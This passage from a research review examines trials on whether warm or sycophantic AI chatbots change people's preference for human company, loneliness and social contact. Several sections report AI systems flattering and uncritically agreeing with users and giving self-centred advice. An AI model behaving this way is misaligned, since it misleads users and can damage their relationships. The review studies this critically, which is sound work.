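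The main trial used five doses between −1 and +1, with about 400 people on each. The team also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about personal matters, such as health, work and relationships, and the other half to debate British policy. They separately randomized whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. The main trial and the separate trial in which people talked to the AI only once included 3,534 people in total.

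### Less engaging but more missed

Participants rated the AI after every session and answered weekly questions about their attachment to it. The table compares the average for the two relationship-seeking doses with the average for the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
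| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could easily be chance) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell at every dose, faster at warmer ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose at every dose, faster at warmer ones |
| Seeing it as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

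The warm AI became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, while the cold AI became more engaging by 0.19. The gap between them therefore narrowed by nearly 7 points (19 × 0.36) from the first session to the twentieth, with slightly more than half of the change coming from the cold AI.

More warmth did not always have a stronger effect. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5, and participants liked the AI less at a dose of 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median model from 2025 behaved like theirs at a dose of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered Llama to the dose with the most effect.

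After a month with a warm AI, participants still thought of it as more of a tool than a friend on average, but they had moved noticeably toward "friend" on the scale. This shift matters for the theory of belonging because Baumeister and Leary allowed that perceiving that someone cares may be enough to satisfy the need to belong. Participants also became somewhat more willing to believe that AI systems are really conscious (by 4.9 points), which did not happen after a single conversation.

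Memory made little difference to most of these results, even though participants could tell whether their AI had it. This is mild evidence against the idea that people become attached to an AI because it knows their history, although a month of short chats doesn't build up much history.

The growth in sadness is harder to interpret. Most of it appeared in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so it may partly reflect that coming loss. However, all the groups were about to lose access, and sadness still grew more in those with warmer AI.

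To check these answers against behaviour, the team told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down. They could say goodbye to the AI or finish at once, and saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Of the participants, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who didn't. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

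The goodbyes are weaker evidence about the effect of warmth. They were most common at the moderately warm dose but fairly common at the coldest, so the overall difference between warm and cold AI was small enough to be due to chance. Some people who said goodbye to the coldest AI may have hoped for a kinder reply than they got. Afterwards, 15.8% of them felt more negative about it, compared with at most 3.5% at any other dose.

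### People who wanted the AI more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by sadness at parting. They then worked out whether liking and wanting rose or fell for each participant.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

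The 23.0% in the second row wanted the AI more while liking it less, as Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction describes. The team calls this pattern a signal of dependency. To express how much warmth contributed to it, they used the number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

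Warm AI raised the share of people with this pattern by about 4 percentage points compared with cold AI, or one additional person for every 23. Personal conversations had the same effect compared with policy debates. The share was about 9 points higher among people who had both a warm AI and personal conversations than among people who had neither, or one additional person for every 11.

The odds ratio for that last comparison was 1.70, which implies that about 27% of the first group and 18% of the second were classified as wanting the AI more and liking it less. The second group had spent the month debating policy with a cold AI, so much of the 23.0% must come from something other than companionship. The method counts any fall in liking and any rise in sadness, however slight, and sadness was rising for most people as the end approached.

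"Harm" is also a strong word for this outcome. Being sad that something is over differs from being driven to seek it, which is what "wanting" means in the theory. Participants had to complete a conversation every weekday, so the trial could not show whether they would have opened the app more often if left to themselves. The increase with warmth is evidence that an AI's manner affects attachment, but 23.0% is a poor estimate of how many users are becoming dependent.

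### Wanting AI more without wanting people less

In the British trial, participants with a warm AI rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than those with a cold one, after adjustment for their answers before the trial. Personal conversations raised it by 7.5 points compared with policy debates, so the subject of conversation mattered at least as much as the AI's manner. Personal topics also moved people towards AI in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Both trials lasted a month, but they were run in different countries with different models.

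Kirk and colleagues measured only the demand for AI, not whether participants wanted human company less. A participant could finish the month more inclined to talk to an AI when nobody is free, but just as keen to see his brother. He might now hesitate if he had to choose between them, but the trial did not give anyone that choice.

The study's closest measure of human contact was a "social health" score, which combined questions about loneliness and social connectedness. The score was 0.04 standard deviations higher with warm AI than with cold AI, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. A sizable effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, at least within a month.

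Emotional health was the same with warm and cold AI. It was slightly worse among people who discussed personal matters than among those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). People were in a better mood after talking with the warm AI than with the cold one, but this benefit shrank over the sessions.

These results cannot separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery, because the steering vector that made the AI warmer also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of doses. Participants who grew attached to the warm AI might have been responding to its jokes and confidences, or to being told that they were right.

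### When the AI takes the user's side

Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the AI agreed with users while keeping its friendliness constant. All their AIs ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 and had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic AI supported whatever view the user took, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people even without being told to, the team added a second step to remove any affirmation from the neutral AI's replies.

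In their first study, they asked 228 Americans to describe a personal problem and rate how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People cared much more about emotional support from a person than from an AI (d = 0.77), and more about having their strengths recognised (d = 0.64). The source made no difference to how important they rated practical information.

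In a second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but was no more informative. It did better on the kinds of support that people mainly hope to get from friends.

The third study tested whether this affects how people think about a friend. The 592 participants described a problem, named the person they would normally take it to, and discussed the problem with one of the two AIs. They then imagined discussing it with the person they had named. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18).

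They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than in the full group, which included romantic partners.

People who feel they have said enough could talk less with friends without any change in preference. The effort participants expected is closer to a change in preference, but they were predicting a conversation that never took place. Commuters in Chicago and London were also pessimistic about talking to strangers, and a real conversation corrected their predictions. Participants here may have predicted more accurately because they were thinking of people they knew well, but nobody tested this.

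The study also had no group that didn't talk to the AI, so the difference could have arisen because the AI's agreement made friends seem like harder work, or because a balanced conversation left people clearer about their problem and more confident about explaining it.

### Three weeks of agreement

For their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample similar to the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with an AI over three weeks, while a fourth group used no AI. The researchers analyzed data from 1,364 people. The conversations were about times when the user was considering, or had done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The team chose these topics because uncritical support could be harmful in such situations, so the results may exaggerate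 the effects of agreement in ordinary chat.

Every week participants said how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. People with the neutral AI favoured friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) among people with the sycophantic AI, who ended the study nearly as inclined to ask the AI as to ask friends and family. Participants were comparing the AI with people they knew and trusted, rather than with a stranger as in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

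This is among the best evidence that an AI's behaviour can change people's stated preference between AI and people, but it has two limits. The gap could be smaller because people favoured the AI more, friends less, or both. The gap was also already smaller in the early weeks and stayed that way, so the effect did not clearly grow with use. A habit should strengthen with repetition, so this pattern looks more like people discovering that one AI is nicer to talk to than another.

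Habit also doesn't easily explain why the groups differed, since everyone assigned to an AI talked to it on the same schedule. But the comparison-standards theory predicts that an agreeable AI will have a larger effect than a neutral one.

The team investigated why the gap narrowed using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change. Feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the narrowing, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good after them for 34%. The shares add up to more than 100% because these feelings overlap. Greater certainty about one's own views did not explain the effect, so people seem to have been drawn to the AI more by how it made them feel than by any confidence it gave them.

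### Why people became less satisfied with their friends

Those who used the sycophantic AI also ended up 0.19 points less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one, but they spent about as much time with other people (d = −0.03). Satisfaction could easily change before habits do, because three weeks is a short time and work and family determine much of most people's social contact.

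Ibrahim and colleagues explain the drop in satisfaction by how people compared the AI with other humans. With the neutral AI, people felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the difference was only 0.13. This narrower difference accounted for about 0.08 of the 0.19-point drop, or 41%. How well people felt the AI understood them did not alone account for the drop. The groups did not differ reliably in how well they felt other humans understood them, so the sycophantic AI had apparently narrowed the difference without making friends seem less understanding.

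This fits the idea of a raised standard well, though the mediation result is weaker evidence than the drop itself, because the researchers randomized which AI people used but not how understood they felt. Someone who had a disappointing three weeks with friends for other reasons might report both lower satisfaction and a smaller lead for humans over the AI. In the analysis, one would then wrongly appear to cause the other.

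The AI's advice is another possible cause. The team found that the sycophantic AI gave more self-centred advice that was less considerate of others, and that its users were more willing to act on it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a separate study, published in *Science*, in which advice from sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. If a man follows such advice after quarrelling with his brother, their next evening together may actually be worse, even if his expectations haven't changed.

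Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this explanation in a further study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or find it harder to see their side than those who had used the neutral AI. This is evidence against the idea that the AI immediately worsens people's opinion of their friends, but three weeks of one-sided advice could still gradually change how people behave.

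The two explanations have different implications for preferences. A raised standard would be a change in the user and would affect all his friendships, whereas bad advice would damage only the relationships he had mishandled, and an apology might repair them.

It is also unclear which group changed, since the neutral AI may have improved people's social lives, perhaps by making them think about the other person's point of view. The three AI groups did not differ in emotional well-being, and there were signs that AI users did slightly better than the group without AI. But that group had no task between the first and last surveys, so any benefit could have come from regularly reflecting on one's problems rather than from the AI itself.

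The main effects were no larger in people with weak social networks, an agreeable personality or prior trust in AI advice. If this holds up, the effect of agreement is not confined to lonely users, though a trial of this size could miss modest differences between subgroups.

### First impressions and later ones

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a brief exchange with each of the three AIs, labelled only A, B and C, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity.

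Each exchange lasted only three turns, shorter than even the first session in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, when the warm AI's advantage was largest. If participants had chosen after twenty conversations, fewer might have picked the sycophantic AI. A company that judges its models by users' ratings of single conversations would also miss any such change in preference.

It is less clear whether the appeal of agreement fades in the same way, because the two trials had different results for how understood participants felt. In the British trial, this feeling declined over the month, fastest with the warmest AI. In the American trial, it rose slightly over three weeks, more with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The British trial's design may partly explain the difference, since half of its participants debated policy with an AI that had to argue for one side, which was unlikely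 to make them feel understood. The appeal of warmth may also fade faster than that of agreement. An AI's made-up stories about its life could become tiresome within weeks, whereas its support for the user's latest decision is always about something new. No experiment has yet varied warmth and agreement separately over time.

### Companions that people only imagined

Some news coverage makes a stronger claim than either trial supports. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. They asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that responded with deep empathy, and half read about one that gave generic replies. Students who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected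 to other people, and feeling close to the chatbot seemed to explain both answers.

A second experiment with 350 students added augmented reality, which places a digital figure in the user's surroundings through a phone camera. Students in the augmented reality groups watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them (Petrova, 2026, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*). The expected benefits and costs both grew.

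None of these students used the chatbot they were rating, so the experiments measured beliefs about what an empathetic AI does to people. Such beliefs are widespread and may be correct, but people are poor at predicting how much they will enjoy a train journey with a stranger, so they are unlikely to know how months with an avatar would affect their friendships. The experiments provide no evidence that avatars reduce the desire for human company. Testing that still requires a trial in which people use a real avatar for several weeks.

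### How large the effects are and whether they last

The effects on preference and satisfaction in the American trial are small. A drop of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is less than most people would notice in themselves. The shift of 5.8 points out of 100 in the British trial is also small, and it is in an intention that participants might never act on. Small average effects could still matter if they occur across a large share of the people who bring their troubles to an assistant, or if the average includes a minority who change a great deal.

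Both trials also compared a warm or agreeable AI with one cooler than most people use. The relationship-avoiding Llama was colder than the same model without steering, and the neutral GPT-4o was filtered to remove the affirmation it would normally give. These comparisons are good for detecting whether warmth and agreement have any effect. They are less useful for predicting what would happen if someone switched between popular assistants, because the difference in manner, and probably in effect, would be smaller.

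The models are also old. Both date from 2024, and companies have since released several generations of more capable ones. A newer model might understand users better and so be a stronger alternative to their friends, or its developer might have trained it to flatter less. The participants typed to their AI for a few minutes at a time on a researcher's schedule, and in the American trial it kept no memory between conversations. Someone who has spent a year speaking aloud to an AI whenever he likes might respond differently. The finding most likely to carry over to newer systems is that people are more drawn to an AI that makes them feel understood than to one that doesn't.

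Neither team followed up with its participants after the weeks of conversation ended. Checking a month later could have shown whether participants who had used the sycophantic AI were still less satisfied with their friends. If expectations had risen, a few weeks of ordinary conversation might have lowered them again.

The only evidence on whether these effects last comes from participants in Kirk and colleagues' study who talked to the AI once. A month later, those who had talked to a warm AI were no more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one (a difference of 1.3 points, well within chance). Shi and colleagues found that five minutes with a partner influenced what people chose immediately afterwards. Such an effect may fade within weeks unless further conversations renew it.

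## Experiments that add AI conversation to daily life or remove it

The trials of warmth and agreement mostly compared one AI with another, so they provide little evidence of how the same people would have done without AI. Other researchers have compared AI conversation with playing word games, keeping a journal, talking with a fellow student or carrying on with ordinary life, and one team took AI away from people who already used it. None of these trials offered participants a choice between a person and an AI. They measured loneliness and sometimes social contact, so preferences can only be inferred from the results.

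Loneliness and contact are more informative together than apart. WHO's definition of loneliness amounts to a subtraction:

loneliness = connection wanted − connection felt

If the man sees his friends less and grows lonelier, he probably still wants company. If his desire for contact had shrunk along with the contact itself, the gap between them would not have widened. If he sees his friends less and feels no lonelier, his desire may have shrunk or the AI may be filling the gap. This reasoning is only a rough guide, because answers to loneliness questionnaires also depend on mood.

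### Relief after a conversation

An AI can relieve loneliness for a short time. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, first found signs of this in users' reviews of companion apps. Reviews are weak evidence, since people who got nothing from an app may have deleted it without writing one. In one of the team's later experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube. Another experiment lasted a week, and the 2026 version of the paper, in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, describes its results as "momentary reductions" in loneliness.

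Someone may feel less lonely after each conversation with an AI but be as lonely as ever by the next evening, just as a daily painkiller can reduce pain without curing its cause. That would suggest that he still wants human company as much as before, though the nightly relief could keep him from seeking it.

A fall in loneliness over a longer period is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. People often join such programmes when they feel at their worst, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway.

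### AI conversation compared with other daily activities

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or, as an equally solitary comparison, to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

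The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured with questions such as whether people felt they belonged in their community. They also gave similar ratings of how their daily task had affected their relationships with family and friends.

The groups did differ on a more direct measure of wanting company. In each survey, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted or needed company, support and someone to talk to "right now". The Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the word-game group. The groups did not differ significantly on day 1 or day 21.

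So talking to Replika showed no sign of reducing the desire for company, and may have increased it for a while. Under Baumeister and Leary's idea of satiation, the desire should have fallen if Replika had met part of the need. However, the questions did not specify human company, so a participant who had come to look forward to Replika might also have scored higher. The word games may also have absorbed people enough to lower their scores. Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups on five scales at three or four points each, and that many comparisons would produce about one significant difference by chance alone.

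Some people can change a good deal even when the average effect is zero. Participants who most wanted company on day 1 tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike tended to think it had affected their relationships more (0.52), mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that a chatbot influences people's relationships to the extent that they treat it as humanlike. Their evidence is thin, because seeing Replika as humanlike did not predict scores for social health. In the other group, participants who attributed more humanlike qualities to the word games also tended to think the games had affected their relationships more, though the correlation was weaker (0.33). Word games are unlikely to have changed many relationships, so part of this correlation, and of the 0.52 correlation for Replika, may come from people who give high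 ratings to everything.

According to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 296 new university students. They assigned the students to text either a highly supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student every day, or to write in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that after two weeks only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

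The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words does not explain its failure. But students expressed empathy in return more often to a person than to the chatbot. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they give support as well as receive it. This is consistent with the friendship research that Baumeister and Leary cite.

The students' circumstances offer a simpler explanation. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* adds that the paired students first met face to face and that about a third exchanged contact details. These new university students may have made a friend, and that may have mattered more than the texting. They were also not very lonely to begin with, so the chatbot had little loneliness to relieve.

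The students' behavior after the study is the closest these trials come to an observed choice. Those who had texted a person were the most likely to continue their routine, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. This suggests that students found the chatbot more attractive than journaling but less attractive than a peer. However, a fellow student can also write first, and ignoring a message is rude, so some conversations between students may have continued out of politeness.

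Another study of students was more favorable to AI. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that loneliness fell more among students who used Replika than among those who relied on standard psychological support activities. The Replika users also became less socially anxious and more confident in social situations. If those gains carried over to meeting people, they would support the stimulation hypothesis.

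### AI conversation compared with ordinary life

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports by far the largest of these trials, with 12,365 French adults. The researchers asked half of them to talk to an AI tool of their choice about personal matters, such as their feelings, goals or worries, at least once a day for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which for some included talking to AI.

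Before the main trial, the team set out two opposing predictions in its *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026). AI might help people cope with their feelings and so spend more time with friends and family, or it might become a comfortable alternative to seeing them. The results fit the second prediction. The group assigned to AI conversation became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov reports that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated the AI conversations as pleasant.

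Fréget and colleagues' abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a trial this large can detect very small effects. They planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If that were the true effect on loneliness, a random person from the AI group would be lonelier than one from the control group about 52 times in 100.

However, the effect on people who actually had the conversations is probably larger than the difference between the groups. The main analysis compares everyone assigned to talk to an AI with everyone who was not, including those who ignored the instruction. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, and it keeps the groups comparable at the price of diluting the effect:

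effect on those who followed the instruction ≈ difference between groups / extra share who had the conversations

To use invented figures, a difference of 0.06 and an extra share of 60% would imply an effect of 0.10. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), participants themselves recorded the days on which they had a personal conversation with an AI. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not check these records.

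Lost time alone doesn't easily explain the drop in contact, since a brief AI conversation takes only a few minutes, not enough to displace dinner with a friend. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that he could imagine AI conversations that "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call anybody. People might also have felt that they had already talked about their day, as some did after using the sycophantic AI in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. Either effect would temporarily reduce people's interest in seeing others, even if they didn't prefer the AI's company.

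Contact with other people fell and loneliness rose, so by the subtraction above, participants still wanted more company than they were getting, and the AI evidently did not make up the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI makes people content to be alone, at least within a month. It is still bad news, because participants were seeing less of other people while missing them.

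The trial may have measured the effect of daily self-examination more than the effect of AI, because one group thought about its feelings and worries every day and the other had no such task. Writing about them in a diary might have had the same effect. Li's trial compared a chatbot with a journal and found similar results, but it was much too small to settle the question. Some participants in the French trial may also have found it dispiriting to be told to confide in a machine.

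In the American trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, there were signs that people who discussed personal matters with an AI did slightly better than a group that used none. As in the other trial, the group without AI had no regular task, so regular reflection could in principle explain both results. It might help in one trial and harm in the other, because thinking through a specific problem differs from dwelling on worries every day.

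### People who used AI more than they had to

In the month-long trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked 981 participants about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned topic and the choice of text or voice had no significant effect on any of these. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

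The researchers randomly assigned the topics but not the extra time people spent chatting, so people who were already lonely may have talked to the chatbot for longer. Heavy use might still make people lonelier. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports associations in both directions over a year.

In the same trial, Shi and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics became less likely to say they would choose a human for personal conversations than people assigned non-personal topics. But Fang and colleagues found no corresponding difference in how much the groups socialised. So people can become more willing to confide in an AI without measurably seeing less of others, at least over a month. Social habits may take longer to change, or the new preference may be too weak to affect them.

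### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

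Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of the participants, a fifth had never used it for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, two weeks without AI changed the participants' social lives. The table shows the difference between the groups' changes from the start of the study, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Fourteen days without AI compared with one |
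|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 (could be chance) |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 (could easily be chance) |

The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, but it grew by about 0.02 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over two weeks. Chance would rarely produce such a trend. Working time hardly changed, so the extra socialising does not seem to have replaced work.

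Of the group that gave up AI for two weeks, 41.5% reported better social interactions and 42.3% reported little or no change. Some (7.7%) turned to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. Others mentioned having more free time or paying closer attention in conversation. Asking a sister how long to roast a chicken may lead to ten minutes of family news, which someone who asks ChatGPT instead would miss even if he had no wish to avoid her.

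Two weeks after the experiment, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had spent fourteen days without AI were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group, and they reported using AI less. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who had gone without AI may have been less inclined to move to other assistants, or may only have thought that they had cut down.

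Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and only 1,250 met all their conditions, which included being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who depended on an AI for comfort, or could not do their job without one, would probably have refused. The results might therefore be quite different among people closely attached to an AI companion.

Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and some may have expected a break from technology to make them more sociable. But if they had only wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported being happier too, and there was no significant effect on their emotional state or general well-being. The control group also went without AI, for a single day, which should have reduced the difference in expectations between the groups but not removed it.

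More people finished in the fourteen-day group (85.9%) than in the one-day group (74.3%), perhaps because the longer abstention earned a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. If sociable people were more likely to drop out of the one-day group, the comparison would make two weeks without AI look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to adjust for such differences and got similar estimates. About 19% of those who finished the fourteen-day condition had used AI when they were supposed to abstain, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. Based on the reported significance level, the true effect on loneliness could plausibly be from almost zero to about 0.19.

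### Why some trials find harm and others find nothing

Small trials can miss effects that large ones detect. A common rule gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting when it compares the final scores of two groups:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
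|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games | 78 and 77 | 0.45 |
| Supportive chatbot or journal | About 99, if the groups were equal | 0.40 |
| Personal or non-personal topics (MIT and OpenAI) | About 330 | 0.22 |
| Fourteen days or one day without AI | 306 and 319 | 0.22 |
| Daily personal AI conversation or ordinary life (planned) | 4,000 | 0.06 |

Trials that survey people repeatedly or adjust for their starting scores can detect smaller effects, which is how Zhao and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.10. If talking to Replika had increased loneliness by 0.10, Guingrich and Graziano would have had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it. Their result makes a large average effect unlikely but is compatible with a small one in either direction.

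The comparison groups differed too. Guingrich and Graziano's control group played word games, which take up as much time as a chatbot. If AI harms people's social lives by taking up their time, both groups would have been harmed equally and the trial would have found no difference. Comparing AI users with people who carry on as usual captures that harm, along with any effect of having a new daily chore. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to talk to an AI instead of doing a crossword, and the second for deciding whether to take up a daily AI conversation.

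Differences in daily time with AI explain less. Fréget and colleagues found harm from one short conversation a day, which may have taken no longer than the ten minutes with Replika. Years of use may matter more than daily minutes. In the removal trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer when they gave up AI, while their usual daily time with it made no difference. A month of added AI use can't reproduce a habit of turning to AI first that formed over years. But early adopters differ from later ones in other ways, and the researchers could not assign when people started using AI.

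Whether participants wanted the AI also matters. The French trial assigned AI conversation to adults in general, many of whom would never have chosen to confide in a machine. In the short experiments by Shi and colleagues, only people who had asked for an AI clearly rated it above a human. The average harm in the French trial may therefore overstate the harm to voluntary users. Among voluntary heavy users, the bias may run the other way, because some were probably struggling before they started.

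The timing of the questions explains some of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely around the time of a conversation, whereas the French team measured loneliness and meals at the end of a month. The French participants enjoyed their conversations but ended up lonelier.

### Whether the desire for people had changed

Zhao and colleagues found that when people went without AI for two weeks, their contact with others rose and their loneliness fell. If AI had reduced their desire for company, they should have spent more time alone or craved the AI. Participants apparently still wanted company enough to benefit from it and had the social skills to find it. The displacement hypothesis predicts this result, and Stigler and Becker would expect it if AI had made help easier to get without changing what people want.

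However, most of these participants used AI mainly for work and seldom talked to it about personal matters, so there was little reason to think their desire for human company had changed in the first place. The trial is good evidence that someone can lose human contact without coming to prefer a machine, but it is weak evidence about people who confide in an AI every evening instead of talking to friends or family.

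Because the AI was unavailable, participants also had no chance to choose people over it. Someone who asks a colleague for help when ChatGPT is blocked may go back to ChatGPT once the block is lifted, and the usage records give some reason to suspect that many did. Their contact with people could have recovered without any change in their preference.

The growing difference in time spent socialising has two possible explanations. Arranging to see people takes a few days, so contact might rise slowly even if the desire for it never changed. Or the habit of seeing people may have weakened and been building up again, as in Becker and Murphy's model. A rebuilt habit should keep contact up for a while after AI returned, whereas an increase that happened only because AI was unavailable should not last. The follow-up survey could not test this directly because it measured loneliness and AI use but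 not contact. The lasting drop in loneliness fits a rebuilt habit, but it could also be explained by people having revived a few friendships during the two weeks.

A stronger test would randomly assign people who already use AI for company to go without it for several weeks, then let them choose between the AI and a friend who is free that evening. If they had come to want human company less, many would miss the AI during those weeks and then choose it over the friend.

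## Studies that follow users for months or a year

None of the trials assigned people to AI conversation for much longer than a month, which may be too short to weaken a friendship. Researchers can cover a longer period by surveying people who already use AI and surveying them again months later. These people choose the AI, the topic and the time, as in ordinary life. But they also choose how much to use it, so heavy users may differ from light users in ways unrelated to AI.

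### Four surveys in a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months and how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use, and average use hardly changed over the year.

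A within-person lagged analysis avoids comparing heavy users with light ones. It compares each person with his own average, and checks whether a change in one thing comes before a change in another. In its simplest form:

isolation next time = a × isolation now + b × AI use now + everything else

Here isolation and AI use are distances from the person's own average. Suppose the man who talks to an AI in the evenings usually scores 2 out of 5 for AI use, but 4 in the spring. If b were 0.1 (an invented figure), his isolation in the summer should be 0.2 points above his usual level, plus whatever carries over from the spring. Swapping isolation and AI use in the equation tests whether isolation comes before use.

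This method accounts for anything constant about the man, such as shyness or living alone, because it is already part of his averages. It does not account for things that change during the year, so Folk and Dunn also asked about house moves, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that major life events were not followed by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results, but the list of events did not include a depression that comes on slowly. The method also misses any change that was complete before the first survey. If the man lost interest in his friends two years ago, his averages already reflect that low interest.

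Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

### Why the two measures of loneliness disagree

Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected used chatbots more later on, but heavier chatbot use was not followed by a significant fall in connection.

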